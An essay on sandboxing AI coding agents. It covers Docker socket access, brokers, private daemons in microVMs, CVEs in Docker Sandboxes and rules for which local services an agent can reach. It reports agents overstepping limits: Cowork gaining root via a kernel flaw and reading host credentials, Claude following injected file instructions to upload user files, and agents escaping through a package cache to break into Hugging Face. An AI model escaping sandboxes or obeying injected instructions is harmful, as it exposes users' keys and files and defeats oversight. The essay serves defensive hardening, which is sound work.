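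The feature gives less protection to the employee's files. Containers can still share folders from the host, and Docker's example shares the whole home folder. The ban on mounting the socket applies to containers, so it would not stop an agent in a process sandbox on a Mac from using the socket directly. If the sandbox allowed that connection, the agent could create a container with access to the employee's home folder.

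Some tools, including Testcontainers and software that builds container images, stop working without the socket, so administrators can allow particular images to use it. Docker checks each image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so a malicious image can't get access by using an approved name.

A digest identifies the software in an image but not the commands that software will receive. Docker's examples approve an image containing the Docker command-line program, which runs any Docker command it is given. Administrators can also extend an exception to images built on an approved one, in which case an agent that can build images could add its own code and still get the socket.

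Administrators can also limit which Docker commands an approved container may send. Docker recommends blocking chosen commands, such as those that build or publish images, and allowing the rest. The example for Testcontainers does this and leaves container creation available, because the tool cannot work without it. An administrator who knows exactly which commands a tool needs can use the stricter option of allowing only those.

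The check on socket mounts had a flaw, CVE-2026-6406, with a severity score of 8.8. According to Docker (2026), the check covered only one of the ways to request the socket for a container. A container could therefore get full access to the daemon, along with the user's login details for any image registries (services that store container images). An attacker first had to be able to run Docker commands on the machine.

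Docker fixed CVE-2026-6406 in version 4.59.0, after it had affected versions from 4.41.0 onward. Docker advised anyone who could not update to restrict who could run Docker commands. The fix was available by February 23, 2026, when Docker released the later version 4.62.0, and the vulnerability record came out on May 22.

An administrator could easily have missed all three flaws, because a test with an ordinary forbidden request would have shown the plugin or Enhanced Container Isolation working correctly. Finding the flaws meant looking for unusual requests with the same effect the forbidden request would have had if allowed.

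### D-Bus filters

Flatpak puts a filtering proxy between sandboxed applications and D-Bus. The proxy's rules list the services an application may contact and can limit the application to particular operations.

Narrowing access works well for a service with a narrow job, such as showing notifications, but badly for systemd's per-user manager, because starting a program of the caller's choice is one of its normal operations. A rule that allows this operation gives a confined agent a way out, even if it blocks all the others. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to know what each service does with a message, not just the operation's name.

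### A broker with one operation

A broker is an intermediary that accepts a few fixed requests from the sandbox and passes only those to a privileged service. Docker Desktop's privileged helper on Windows works in much the same way, with a short list of tasks.

Suppose Alice's agent only needs to run her project's tests. She could give it a filtered Docker socket that allows new containers, or write a broker whose only operation is to run the tests in a fixed image. The broker would create the container itself, using settings that Alice chose.

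| Choice | Filter over the Docker API | Broker that runs the tests |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Image | The agent chooses, within any limits in the filter | Alice chooses |
| Program to run | The agent chooses | Alice chooses the test command, but the agent writes the tests |
| Host folders | The agent chooses, and the filter must recognize every unsafe request | The project folder only |
| Privileges and network | The agent chooses any setting that the filter does not block | Alice chooses |
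| Other containers | Within reach unless the filter blocks them or tracks their owners | No access |
| When and how often | The agent chooses unless the filter limits it | The agent chooses unless the broker limits it |

The broker is easier to check because Alice only has to understand one operation. A new Docker setting gives the agent no new options, because the agent never writes the request that Docker receives.

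The agent can still run almost any code inside the container, because it writes the tests. The container's settings therefore have to be strict enough to confine hostile code, and even then a kernel flaw could let that code escape.

Alice can also accidentally give the agent its choices back. If the broker reads the container's settings from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file. If the broker accepts a folder name from the agent, it has to check where the name really leads, because an unchecked path let every Flatpak application reach the host in 2026. The tests can also leave files in the project folder that an editor or Git later runs, as in several of the Cursor flaws.

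A broker takes work to write and maintain. A project might need a database this month and a message queue the next, and somebody has to add support for each. If Alice responds by letting the agent specify any image and any settings, she has rebuilt the Docker API, probably with less testing than the original.

Claude Code has a similar intermediary for passwords and access tokens, a feature Anthropic calls masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real token, and the sandbox's proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved sites, so the command can use the token without being able to read or copy it.

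Masking does not limit what the token can do. If a GitHub token allows its holder to delete a repository, a command that can send requests to GitHub may be able to delete it too. Masking therefore works best with a token that has few permissions. The user also has to specify which domains may receive each token, because otherwise the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed domain.

### Commands that run outside the sandbox

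Claude Code has a list of commands that it runs outside its sandbox, and Anthropic suggests using this list for Docker. The list limits which commands run outside the sandbox, but not what those commands can do there.

Claude Code checks the text of the whole command line against the list of commands allowed outside the sandbox. If Claude joins two commands, both must match the list, or the whole line stays in the sandbox. An entry for Docker does not cover a script that uses Docker internally. These rules make it harder for Claude to run an unrelated command outside the sandbox along with an approved one.

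A list of commands excluded from the sandbox is also awkward for tests. With a tool like Testcontainers, the test program connects to Docker itself, so the command Claude runs may not include `docker`. To let the tests reach Docker, the user has to exclude the whole test command, and the tests then run with the user's full access even if Claude wrote them.

Anthropic suggests excluding only Docker Compose commands from the sandbox, as a narrower option than excluding all of Docker. Compose starts a group of containers described in a project file, which also lists the host folders shared with them. Anthropic warns that Claude can edit this file and then run it outside the sandbox. Claude can therefore change what an excluded command does without changing the command itself.

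Making that file read-only for Claude would help if the restriction covers both its file tools and its shell commands. The file may also refer to scripts and other settings that need the same protection. Many developers want an agent to edit these files, so the restriction may block the task they have given it.

A project's own settings can exclude commands from the sandbox, just as they can open sockets, unless an administrator or the user has made the sandbox mandatory in a way that overrides them. Excluded commands still go through Claude Code's permission rules, but in some modes those rules do not involve a person.

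### Approval of each command

A person, unlike a filter, can judge whether a command makes sense for the task. Alice may know that her agent has no reason to touch Docker while correcting a spelling mistake. But she normally sees only the command, and its effect may depend on a script or Compose file that the agent has just changed. To decide correctly, she would have to read those files each time.

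Anthropic draws a similar distinction between permission rules and the sandbox. Claude Code checks a command's text against permission rules before running it, and in "auto" mode a separate model also judges whether the command is safe. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so the sandbox's limits still apply if the command does more than its text suggests. A command that the user approves to run outside the sandbox doesn't have this second protection.

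When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the permission mode determines who approves a retry outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a separate model decides. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry normally runs without approval.

An earlier approval can also cover more than the user intended. A rule that always allows a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox after a failure, though the user may have written the rule because the sandbox made the command seem safe. Users can prevent this by adding a rule that requires a prompt for every unsandboxed retry, or by turning such retries off.

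The evidence that asking the user helps is weak. OpenHands, which stops to ask, overstepped least in the tests by Qu and colleagues, but the products differed in other ways, and OpenHands later did worst in *SNARE*. Neither comparison shows how carefully developers read prompts when they are tired and have already seen dozens that day.

A sandbox can make approval more useful by reducing the number of prompts. Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking and reserve prompts for commands that need to run outside the sandbox. A developer who sees two prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who sees a prompt for every command. This advantage disappears if the project needs Docker every few minutes.

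### The case for narrowing

Refusing access to Docker can also weaken security, because developers may respond by turning the sandbox off, just as they may blindly approve everything when there are too many prompts. Zhong and colleagues describe both reactions, but their evidence on sandboxes comes from published complaints, so it does not show what share of developers stop using them.

An imperfect filter is clearly better than an open socket. It can stop accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong container, and it forces an attacker to find a gap. It may also be better than a strict rule that a developer switches off after a week. But it is less safe than a refusal the developer will accept, because the filter must handle every request correctly.

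Filters are most useful for programs that need a few predictable requests, such as a dashboard that lists containers. For a coding agent, a broker with fixed settings is easier to defend if the project needs only one or two operations. If the agent needs to create containers freely, an administrator would have to maintain a filter that covers the whole API. A separate daemon that cannot reach the host's files avoids that problem, because the agent can use the full API without controlling the host.

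## How can an agent that needs containers have them without the host's daemon?

A coding agent can have full use of Docker without controlling the host if it runs in a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon. The agent may send that daemon any request. If it requests a container with access to the root directory, the daemon can share only the virtual machine's root directory, not the host's.

A private daemon is harder to run safely in an ordinary container. It usually needs the container to have elevated privileges, which weaken the only boundary between the agent and the host. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) gives this as a reason to use virtual machines. The article is promotional, written by one of the outside experts Docker calls Captains, but the point is sound. Pasquini and colleagues used such privileges to escape from one penetration-testing agent's container.

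### Docker Sandboxes, layer by layer

Docker Sandboxes is Docker's product for running coding agents with a private daemon. In an earlier, experimental version, the sandbox was itself a container, and users could mount the host's Docker socket inside it, according to Docker's *Advanced configurations* as it stood in January 2026. Docker warned that this gave the agent root-level power over the system and might let it escape, and recommended the option only for people who fully trusted the code. But the guide's example was a developer asking Claude to build an image and run its tests, an everyday task that therefore meant giving up most of the sandbox's protection.

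The current version runs each agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* divides the protection into five layers.

| Layer | What it keeps apart | What stays open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hypervisor | The agent has its own kernel and cannot see the host's processes | Folders and sockets that the host shares with the virtual machine |
| Network | A proxy on the host checks outgoing connections, and sandboxes cannot contact each other directly | Anything that an allowed website lets a visitor do |
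| Docker Engine | The agent's containers and images belong to a daemon inside the virtual machine | Docker commands that a tool server runs on the host |
| Workspace | The user decides whether the agent edits the project folder, works on a copy or gets no folder | Files that the agent changes and the user later runs |
| Credentials | The proxy adds keys to outgoing requests, so the keys stay on the host | Whatever the service lets the holder of the key do |

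The agent has full control inside the virtual machine because its work requires it. The design relies on the hypervisor to keep the consequences inside that machine.

The network layer is weaker than the hypervisor. The proxy normally allows or blocks traffic by destination, so an agent that is allowed to download code from GitHub may also be able to publish a secret there. Some default allowlist entries are broad, such as one that covers every Google service under a shared domain. Docker advises users to remove the entries they don't need.

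The workspace has three modes. With a direct mount, the default for the usual start command, the agent edits the user's real files. In clone mode, the agent makes its changes in a private copy, and the user decides which changes to fetch. The agent can still read everything in the user's repository, including files that Git ignores, where developers often keep passwords. In the third mode, the sandbox has no host folder.

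Nearly all of this is Docker's description of its own product. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* comes from a team that is trying the product, but the team calls its advice provisional and reports no security tests. One of the team's practices, useful with any product, is to keep each project's list of extra allowed domains in a file beside the code, so that colleagues see every addition when they review changes.

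### What the virtual machine costs

In a small speed test for Docker's article, the author built the same website from the same files on the host and in a sandbox. The build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox. The author attributes the difference to ordinary variation and concludes that the microVM adds "essentially zero overhead" to a build.

That conclusion is too broad, because the test covered only one project and ran on a Mac. Docker on a Mac already runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, so the test compared one virtual machine with another. On a Linux laptop, where the host's daemon uses the machine's own kernel, the sandbox could be slower.

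Start-up time matters more to someone who creates many short-lived sandboxes than to someone who works in one all afternoon. Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, starts a machine in 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, according to the same article. Docker uses different software, and the article gives its start-up time only as "in seconds".

This approach has other drawbacks that a speed test doesn't measure. Each sandbox stores its own container images, so two sandboxes that need the same image each download and keep a copy. Software can also behave differently in the virtual machine. The author's build finished correctly but then reported an error, because one component was written for a kernel that divides memory into smaller blocks than the sandbox's kernel does. Finding the cause took half an hour.

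Virtual machines can also fail to start. Anthropic first ran the entire Claude Cowork agent inside one, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. It then moved the program that manages the conversation to the host, so Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault.

### Other ways to provide containers

An agent can build or run containers using a private daemon in a local virtual machine. The alternatives differ in how much of the host they share and how much of Docker they replace.

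| Option | What it shares with the host | What the agent can do with containers | Main cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Private daemon in a local microVM | The hardware, and any folders or sockets the user shares | Use all of Docker | Memory, disk space and start-up time |
| Cloud session | Nothing directly, but it needs the code and often some credentials | Depends on the provider | Fees, and code on another company's machines |
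| Image builder without a daemon | The kernel, and the files the builder can open | Build images | Does not replace Docker for running tests |
| Rootless daemon inside the agent's container | The kernel | Use most of Docker | The outer container usually needs weaker protection |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a program that handles most requests to it | Needs a daemon or builder inside | Slower for some programs, and others do not run |
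| Kata Containers | The hardware, and any folders the operator shares | Needs a daemon or builder inside | A virtual machine for each container or group of containers |

A cloud session protects the laptop best, because the agent works on a different machine from the laptop's files and services. Anthropic runs code for claude.ai chats this way, in gVisor containers on its own servers, and keeps the files only for the session. The agent cannot reach the user's files, which also limits what it can do. The risk moves to the provider's systems and to the credentials in the session. The flaw in Cursor's Cloud Agents, for example, exposed GitHub tokens without endangering anyone's laptop.

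A builder without a daemon, such as Buildah, suits an agent that only has to check whether an image builds. The builder is an ordinary program that does the work itself, so there is no powerful socket to expose. But a build runs commands that the agent may have written, so the builder still has to run in a sandbox. Such a builder also does not help with tools like Testcontainers, which need Docker's API.

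A rootless daemon can also run inside the agent's container, which is a lighter option than a virtual machine. However, Docker's ready-made image for this still needs the outer container to run in privileged mode, which turns off several of the kernel's protections. Although the inner daemon does not run as root, the loss of those protections makes a kernel flaw easier to reach.

gVisor and Kata Containers strengthen the boundary around a container but don't supply a daemon. Kata starts a small virtual machine behind the usual container interface, so an organization can keep its existing container tools. Someone still has to put a private daemon or a builder inside if the agent needs one.

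The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends stronger isolation as the risk rises, in interim guidance on AI agents published on August 20, 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC tells organizations to always run agents in sandboxes. The guidance ranks ways to isolate the computer, from no isolation, where the agent runs beside other work, to dedicated hardware. The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation, because an agent might find a weakness in one layer, and regular checks of their settings. Formal guidance will replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

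NVIDIA recommends using virtualization where possible to give a coding agent's sandbox a kernel separate from the host's. It accepts a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine.

### What still crosses the boundary

An agent that had no contact with the host could not deliver its work, so every version of this design lets something through.

The project folder is the biggest gap in the sandbox. With a direct mount, the agent can change build files, editor tasks and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain points), which the user may then run on the host. Git's usual summary of changes doesn't show hooks. Docker tells users to treat the folder like a contribution from a stranger and review it before running anything. Most of Pillar's findings in Cursor and Antigravity involved this same weakness, which a private daemon doesn't fix.

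Docker's own software, Docker Sandboxes, also had this kind of flaw. It ran certain Git commands on the host and followed settings that an agent could have written (CVE-2026-121614), according to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, which reproduces Docker's descriptions of flaws. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.50.0.

Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, so any process in the virtual machine can use the user's keys. The Cambridge team doesn't list the SSH agent in its table of what a sandbox can reach, but does note there that host secrets stay out unless the user passes them in.

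Local MCP servers are a more direct way around the private daemon because they run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's Docker daemon. If a server gives the agent a broadly written tool, the agent could get some of the access that the virtual machine was supposed to remove. Docker tells users to treat local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host.

Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and updates to the machine broke them. Some also had to work with programs on the host, such as databases, so they could never have run inside the virtual machine.

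New features add more openings. In November 2026, Docker added a setting that lets Claude Code in a sandbox use the host's Chrome browser through Anthropic's extension. The setting is off by default, but access to a browser logged in to the user's accounts gives the agent a lot of power. Docker also closed an older opening that month. Clone mode had offered the agent's repository to the host through a localhost port with no authentication, so other accounts on the computer could read it. Version 0.54.0 uses a socket that only the user can open.

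### Flaws in copying and sharing files

A user who gives the agent no host folder still has to get the finished work out, usually by copying it. Docker packs the files into an archive, and a program on the host unpacks it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026) describes a flaw in the unpacking code, which could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. Someone who controlled the archive's contents could create or overwrite any file the unpacking program could write.

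The flaw affected copying from both ordinary containers and sandboxes. An attack required the user to start the copy, which a developer with an agent in a sandbox may do several times a day. MITRE lists the flaw's severity as 7.1, and NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* warned that attack code was public. Docker fixed the flaw in August 2026, in Docker Sandboxes 0.38.0, Docker Desktop 4.86.0 and Docker Engine 29.7.0.

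The suggested workaround was to unpack only trusted archives. This is poor advice for agent users, who run the agent in a sandbox because they don't trust what it might produce.

Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports two more serious flaws that let malicious code in the virtual machine get past the limits of the shared folder, one through the file server on Macs (CVE-2026-77179, severity 9.4) and the other through a relay that connects the sandbox to Unix sockets on the host (CVE-2026-79994, severity 8.7). Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, released on September 7. It advised people who could not update to use clone mode and add no writable folders.

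The relay flaw might have let an agent with a private daemon reach the host's daemon as well. The relay was meant to connect only to sockets inside the shared folder, but the flaw could make it connect to any Unix socket on the host. Docker's description does not mention the Docker daemon's socket, but the relay might have reached it if it ran under an account that could open that socket.

Another flaw shows why the host has to enforce the limits. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) explains that when a user attached a folder to a running sandbox as read-only, Docker applied the restriction only inside the virtual machine. The host still accepted writes to the folder, so code in the sandbox could change its contents.

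### SharedRoot: a whole disk behind one check

Claude Cowork had a similar weakness with much larger consequences. Researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed it on July 23, 2026, under the name SharedRoot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac had writable access to the host's filesystem, but only root inside the virtual machine could use that access, and the agent ran as an ordinary user.

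The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent used a flaw in the Linux kernel (CVE-2026-46331) to become root in the virtual machine, and could then read and change anything the logged-in Mac user could, including private keys and cloud credentials. No permission prompt appeared.

The failure was in the boundary between an ordinary user and root inside the virtual machine, not in the hypervisor. That boundary depends on the Linux kernel, just as a container does.

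According to Anthropic's account of Cowork's design, the virtual machine mounts the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible". That may have been true for ordinary processes in the virtual machine, but root could see more of the host. Docker Sandboxes could not rely on hiding the host only from ordinary processes, because its agent can become root by design.

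Accomplish AI estimated that the problem exposed about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not fix the sharing directly. The next version of Cowork avoided the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who kept running it locally remained exposed unless they tightened its settings. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls the change a partial mitigation.

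Patching the virtual machine's kernel would stop this attack, but the next flaw of the same kind would expose the host's files again. Sharing only the chosen folder with the virtual machine would protect the rest of the host's disk even if an attacker took over that kernel.

### Credential approvals in Docker Sandboxes

A flaw in the credential proxy could expose a user's key without the agent ever obtaining it. Docker Sandboxes can load kits, which are packages that add tools and settings to a sandbox. A kit may need the user's key for a service such as GitHub, and the user approves this once. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's explanation that the product recorded which destinations the user had approved but did not enforce the list for third-party kits. A later version of the kit could name a different destination, and the proxy would send the key there.

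SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. The user saw no new prompt, and the security logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request. The flaw was present from version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. SC Media advises users to update, review their earlier approvals, and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity.

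The flaw's severity score is only 5.6, partly because an attack needed a user who had approved the service and then started the altered kit. This limits how many people it could affect, but updating a kit is normal. Docker's assurance that keys never enter the virtual machine remained true during an attack, but it didn't protect the key, which went straight from the host to the attacker.

Anthropic's Cowork proxy failed differently. A malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It concluded that established components such as the hypervisor and gVisor had been dependable, and that the proxy it had written itself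 had failed.

Docker's record is similar. stack.watch lists 12 flaws in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, not counting the one in credential approvals. Most are in file sharing, copying, network rules and credential handling, and none came from the agent's control of its private daemon. The list reflects where researchers have looked as well as where the product is weak, and the product is new. Still, the pattern suggests that users who want to reduce the risk should start with what the sandbox shares rather than with the hypervisor.

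### What a private daemon removes, and what it moves

On Alice's laptop, which runs a standard Docker daemon, the agent with access to the Docker socket could reach four kinds of resource through that daemon. A private daemon changes the result for each.

| Resource on the host | With the host's Docker socket | With a private daemon in a virtual machine |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Alice's private key | The agent can read, copy or replace it | The agent cannot copy it, but can use it while Docker forwards her SSH agent |
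| A system file | The agent can change it with root's rights | Out of reach |
| Another container, which runs a database | The agent can stop it, delete it or copy its files | Out of reach, unless Alice allows a network connection to the database |
| The project folder | The agent can read and change it | The same with a direct mount; read-only in clone mode; out of reach if Alice shares no folder |

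The private daemon removes the most dangerous access, which Docker's socket gives to every caller by design. Several programs on the host take its place, each with a narrower job: a file server, a network proxy, a socket relay and a copying tool. Each is a privileged local service that has had serious flaws, but updates can fix them.

Updates do not protect against access that the user grants on purpose. If the user installs a tool server that starts any container the agent asks for, the agent controls the host's daemon again, even though it runs inside a virtual machine.

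## Which local services should a coding agent never reach?

A coding agent should never reach a service that has rights the agent lacks, lets the caller decide how to use them, and cannot tell the agent from its user. The host's Docker daemon is the clearest example. This rule is a synthesis of the documented cases, not an official standard. A developer can apply it to any local service by asking three questions:

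1. Does the service hold rights that the agent lacks?
2. Can the caller choose what the service does with those rights?
3. Can the service tell the agent from its user?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the sandbox should block the service completely.

A local service's rights should be compared with those of the sandboxed agent, not the user. A rootless Docker daemon running as Alice can open only the files she can, but those include the private keys that her sandbox hides from the agent.

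The risk a service poses often depends more on what callers can make it do than on the privileges it runs with. Docker Desktop's helper on Windows runs with system-level rights but performs only a few fixed tasks. systemd's per-user manager has only the user's rights, but it will run any program, so it is the more useful way out for a sandboxed agent.

A coding agent normally runs under the user's account, so few local services can distinguish its requests from the user's. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that many developers let their agents run with the developer's full permissions and accept every action automatically. Docker can check requests through authorization plugins, but iximiuz Labs notes that few people use them.

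The question about identity therefore does little to distinguish one local service from another, but it does suggest a remedy. If the agent has its own account or key, an administrator can give it fewer rights than its user has.

### Never, through a broker, or acceptable

"Never" in this table means that the agent must not connect to the service directly. A broker may still call the service on the agent's behalf, as long as the broker chooses the request.

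| Group | Service | Reason | Usual need | Safer way to meet it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Never | Host container daemons, such as Docker, containerd, Podman and LXD | The caller can get at host files through a new container | Running tests in containers, building images | A private daemon in a virtual machine |
| Never | System service managers, such as systemd and the Windows Service Control Manager | They can start programs with administrator rights | Restarting a development server | The user restarts it |
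| Never | User service managers, such as systemd's per-user manager and the Windows Task Scheduler | They can start any program outside the sandbox | Keeping a server running in the background | Start the server inside the sandbox |
| Never | Launch Services and Apple Events on a Mac | They can open or control applications that have the user's access | Logging in through a browser | The user logs in |
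| Never | Debugging ports on the host | The caller can run code inside the program under test | Finding a fault in a running program | Run the program and debugger inside the sandbox |
| Never | Cloud metadata services | They give out credentials for everything the machine's role permits | Reading cloud storage | A proxy that adds a narrower credential |
| Only through a broker | Key agents, such as ssh-agent and gpg-agent | The caller chooses what to sign, though it cannot copy the key | Signing commits, pushing code | A broker for one repository, or the user does it |
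| Only through a broker | Databases with real or shared data | The caller can change whatever the database account permits | Checking a change against realistic data | Fixed queries, or a copy without private data |
| Acceptable | A test database with disposable data and an ordinary account | The agent gains almost nothing that matters | Running tests | Start it inside the sandbox if possible |
| Acceptable | A package cache that the agent can only read | The agent chooses a package but not where the cache connects | Installing a project's dependencies | Keep the cache updated and watch its traffic |

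Most services in the "never" group have a substitute that works inside the sandbox. Services in the middle group are harder to replace because the work needs the user's own key or data, which a private copy of the service would not have.

A broker, a program on the host that carries out a few defined operations for the agent, suits that group. In Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), the company's president describes an agent that works with an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, through such a program. The agent has no direct access to the board or to the machine's other devices.

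The metadata service belongs in the "never" group even though it only gives out data, because that data includes credentials and the caller decides how to use them. According to Docker, Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July 2026 break-in shows that the attacking agents got access to cloud metadata as they moved through the company's systems.

### Where the rule gives a doubtful answer

The package cache is the hardest case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped through a package cache that OpenAI had allowed them to use. That cache would probably have counted as acceptable under the three questions, because they cover what a service does by design and the agents exploited an unknown flaw. The questions can't reveal such flaws, so a service in the "acceptable" group still needs updates, and someone has to notice when the agent uses it for anything but its intended purpose.

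If an agent can upload packages to a shared cache, other machines may install and run them, so the agent can affect computers it never contacts. The table therefore lists a cache as acceptable only if the agent can read from it but not upload to it.

Key agents are doubtful because the caller has only a limited choice of what to make them do. A signature may open just one code repository, or it may log in to a production server as an administrator, which may be worth more than everything on the laptop. A developer whose key opens important servers should move ssh-agent to the "never" group.

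Some services, such as polkit or a hardware key, may require a person's approval before acting. The prompt should count as distinguishing the agent's requests from the user's only if it shows who is making the request and exactly what will happen.

The answers can also change over time. For example, adding a folder to Docker Desktop's list of shared folders can give the daemon access to more of the host's files. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, gives the example of an organization that reviews an agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on that agent, and an attacker who compromises one of its minor tools inherits all the agent's privileges. A developer should ask the three questions again after installing a tool or adding a login, not just when setting up the sandbox.

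### What published guidance says

Published rules mostly support never letting a coding agent reach the Docker socket. The CIS checklist says no container should mount it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security advice, has a similar rule, which a Docker forum post titled *OWASP Docker Security Cheat Sheet* gives as "Do not expose the Docker daemon socket (even to the containers)".

The US military's configuration standards allow the Docker socket to be mounted inside a container only while an administrator installs one component of Docker Enterprise, according to the rule reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The Docker socket must not be mounted inside any containers* (2024). The rule classifies a violation as medium severity, which seems low given its warning that a mounted socket gives control of the host.

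Docker's exception is much wider. Its president advises rejecting unrestricted host sockets "unless explicitly required". A developer whose tests use Testcontainers could reasonably say the socket is required. Under the three-question rule, that need is a reason to find another way to run the tests, because it doesn't change what the agent can do through the daemon. Docker sells one of the alternatives, so the exception doesn't promote its own product.

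The sources also disagree about how a ban would affect users. Tenable's copy of the CIS item on mounting the socket lists the impact of compliance as "None". That may be true on a server whose containers never manage other containers, but it is wrong for developers who rely on tools like Testcontainers. The CIS item on the `docker` group, according to Tenable, more realistically states that ordinary users will lose some of their ability to build and run containers.

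A laptop can comply with the CIS and military rules while its agent has full use of Docker. Both rules are about mounting the Docker socket in a container, but an agent in a process sandbox can use the socket without a mount. An audit of the laptop's containers would therefore find nothing wrong.

NIST, the US standards institute, published its longer *Application container security guide* (SP 800-190; Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017) years before coding agents came into use. The guide therefore can't settle which services an agent should reach, although the same concerns about privilege apply.

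Guidance on AI agents is closer to the rule in its reasoning but less specific. ASD's ACSC wrote its guidance with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns about confused deputies and recommends giving each agent the least privilege its task requires and its own identity with its own keys, but it names no socket, daemon or local port. A separate identity would help a service tell the agent from its user, but only if the service checks it, and Docker's local socket does not.

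It is also stricter than the rule because it says organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many developers already use coding agents on software that matters to their employers, which goes against that advice regardless of which sockets the agents can reach.

According to DIGIT, the UK NCSC's interim advice says a sandbox should control both the network and the local resources an agent can communicate with. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice. That would exclude even the package cache. It is safer than the table's answer, but it suits a project with stable dependencies better than one that adds a package every day.

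*Agentic Coding*, from HMCTS, the courts service for England and Wales, requires developers to run agents in a development container so that the agents are isolated from other workspaces. A development container with the host's Docker socket mounted would satisfy the container requirement but not isolate the agent, which could use Docker to open the other workspaces.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends access controls, sandboxing, limits on outgoing network traffic and careful handling of secrets. On Linux, a correctly applied traffic limit could still leave the Docker socket within the agent's reach.

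The most specific advice comes from vendors' manuals. In its documentation, Anthropic warns about the Docker socket, debuggers without authentication and Apple Events, and explains how its proxy handles the metadata address. These warnings are credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate gaps in its own sandbox, but they cover only one product and are not a complete list.

### Eight services on one laptop

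Suppose Alice's Linux laptop runs eight services that her coding agent might reach. Five have socket files: the Docker daemon, systemd's per-user manager, the D-Bus session bus, ssh-agent and a tmux server. Three listen only on localhost: a debugger, a PostgreSQL test database and a package cache.

To edit code and run tests, the agent needs the project folder, a test database and a source of packages. It does not need the other six services.

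Alice adds restrictions one at a time. The table shows what the agent's commands can still connect to after each one.

| Service | File rules only | Plus a private network | Plus a block on Unix sockets |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Docker daemon | Open | Open | Closed |
| systemd's per-user manager | Open | Open | Closed |
| D-Bus session bus | Open | Open | Closed |
| ssh-agent | Open | Open | Closed |
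| tmux server | Open | Open | Closed |
| Debugger | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Test database | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Package cache | Open | Closed | Closed |

Rules that only limit which files the agent may change close none of the eight. A developer who tests such a sandbox by trying to write outside the project folder would see the write fail and might wrongly conclude that the agent is confined.

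A private network prevents the agent from reaching the three localhost services, but the agent can still reach the Docker daemon, the most dangerous of the eight services, until the system-call filter blocks Unix sockets.

Alice now has to restore the two things the agent needs. She can keep the host's database closed to the agent and have the tests start their own database inside the sandbox, where it listens on the sandbox's private localhost and holds only disposable data.

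Alice lets the sandbox's proxy connect to the package cache. In Claude Code, an allowed address without a port number covers every port at that address, so leaving out the cache's port would also give the agent access to the debugger. For local servers, Anthropic suggests allowing both the server's name and its numeric address, each with the server's port. If Alice does this and gives the cache its own name, the agent can reach only one of the eight services, on one port.

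Alice has to sign and push the commits herself from an ordinary terminal, and use the host's debugger without the agent's help. These restrictions will break any tests that start containers. If she has such tests, she would do better to move the agent into a virtual machine with a private Docker daemon.

These restrictions do not cover project files that Alice later runs, flaws in the host's kernel or local MCP servers outside the shell sandbox.

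If the agent ran under a separate Linux account, ordinary file permissions would normally keep it away from Alice's ssh-agent, tmux server, session bus and per-user manager. They would also block the Docker socket, as long as she doesn't add the account to the `docker` group. The agent could still reach the localhost services, because file permissions don't restrict which accounts can connect to a port.

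Running the agent under a separate account and on a private network would therefore cut it off from all eight services without blocking Unix sockets, so test programs that use them to communicate with each other would keep working. Giving that account access to the project and the development tools would take some effort. The agent might still reach services that accept requests from any account, such as some on the D-Bus system bus.

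On a Mac, Alice would have to consider launchd, Launch Services and Apple Events instead of systemd and D-Bus. She would need Seatbelt rules for Mach service names and for Apple Events.

### Checking the result

A developer cannot safely rely on results from a different setup. Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group studied coding agents that run on developers' own machines and found that protections vary widely between products, operating systems and configurations, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

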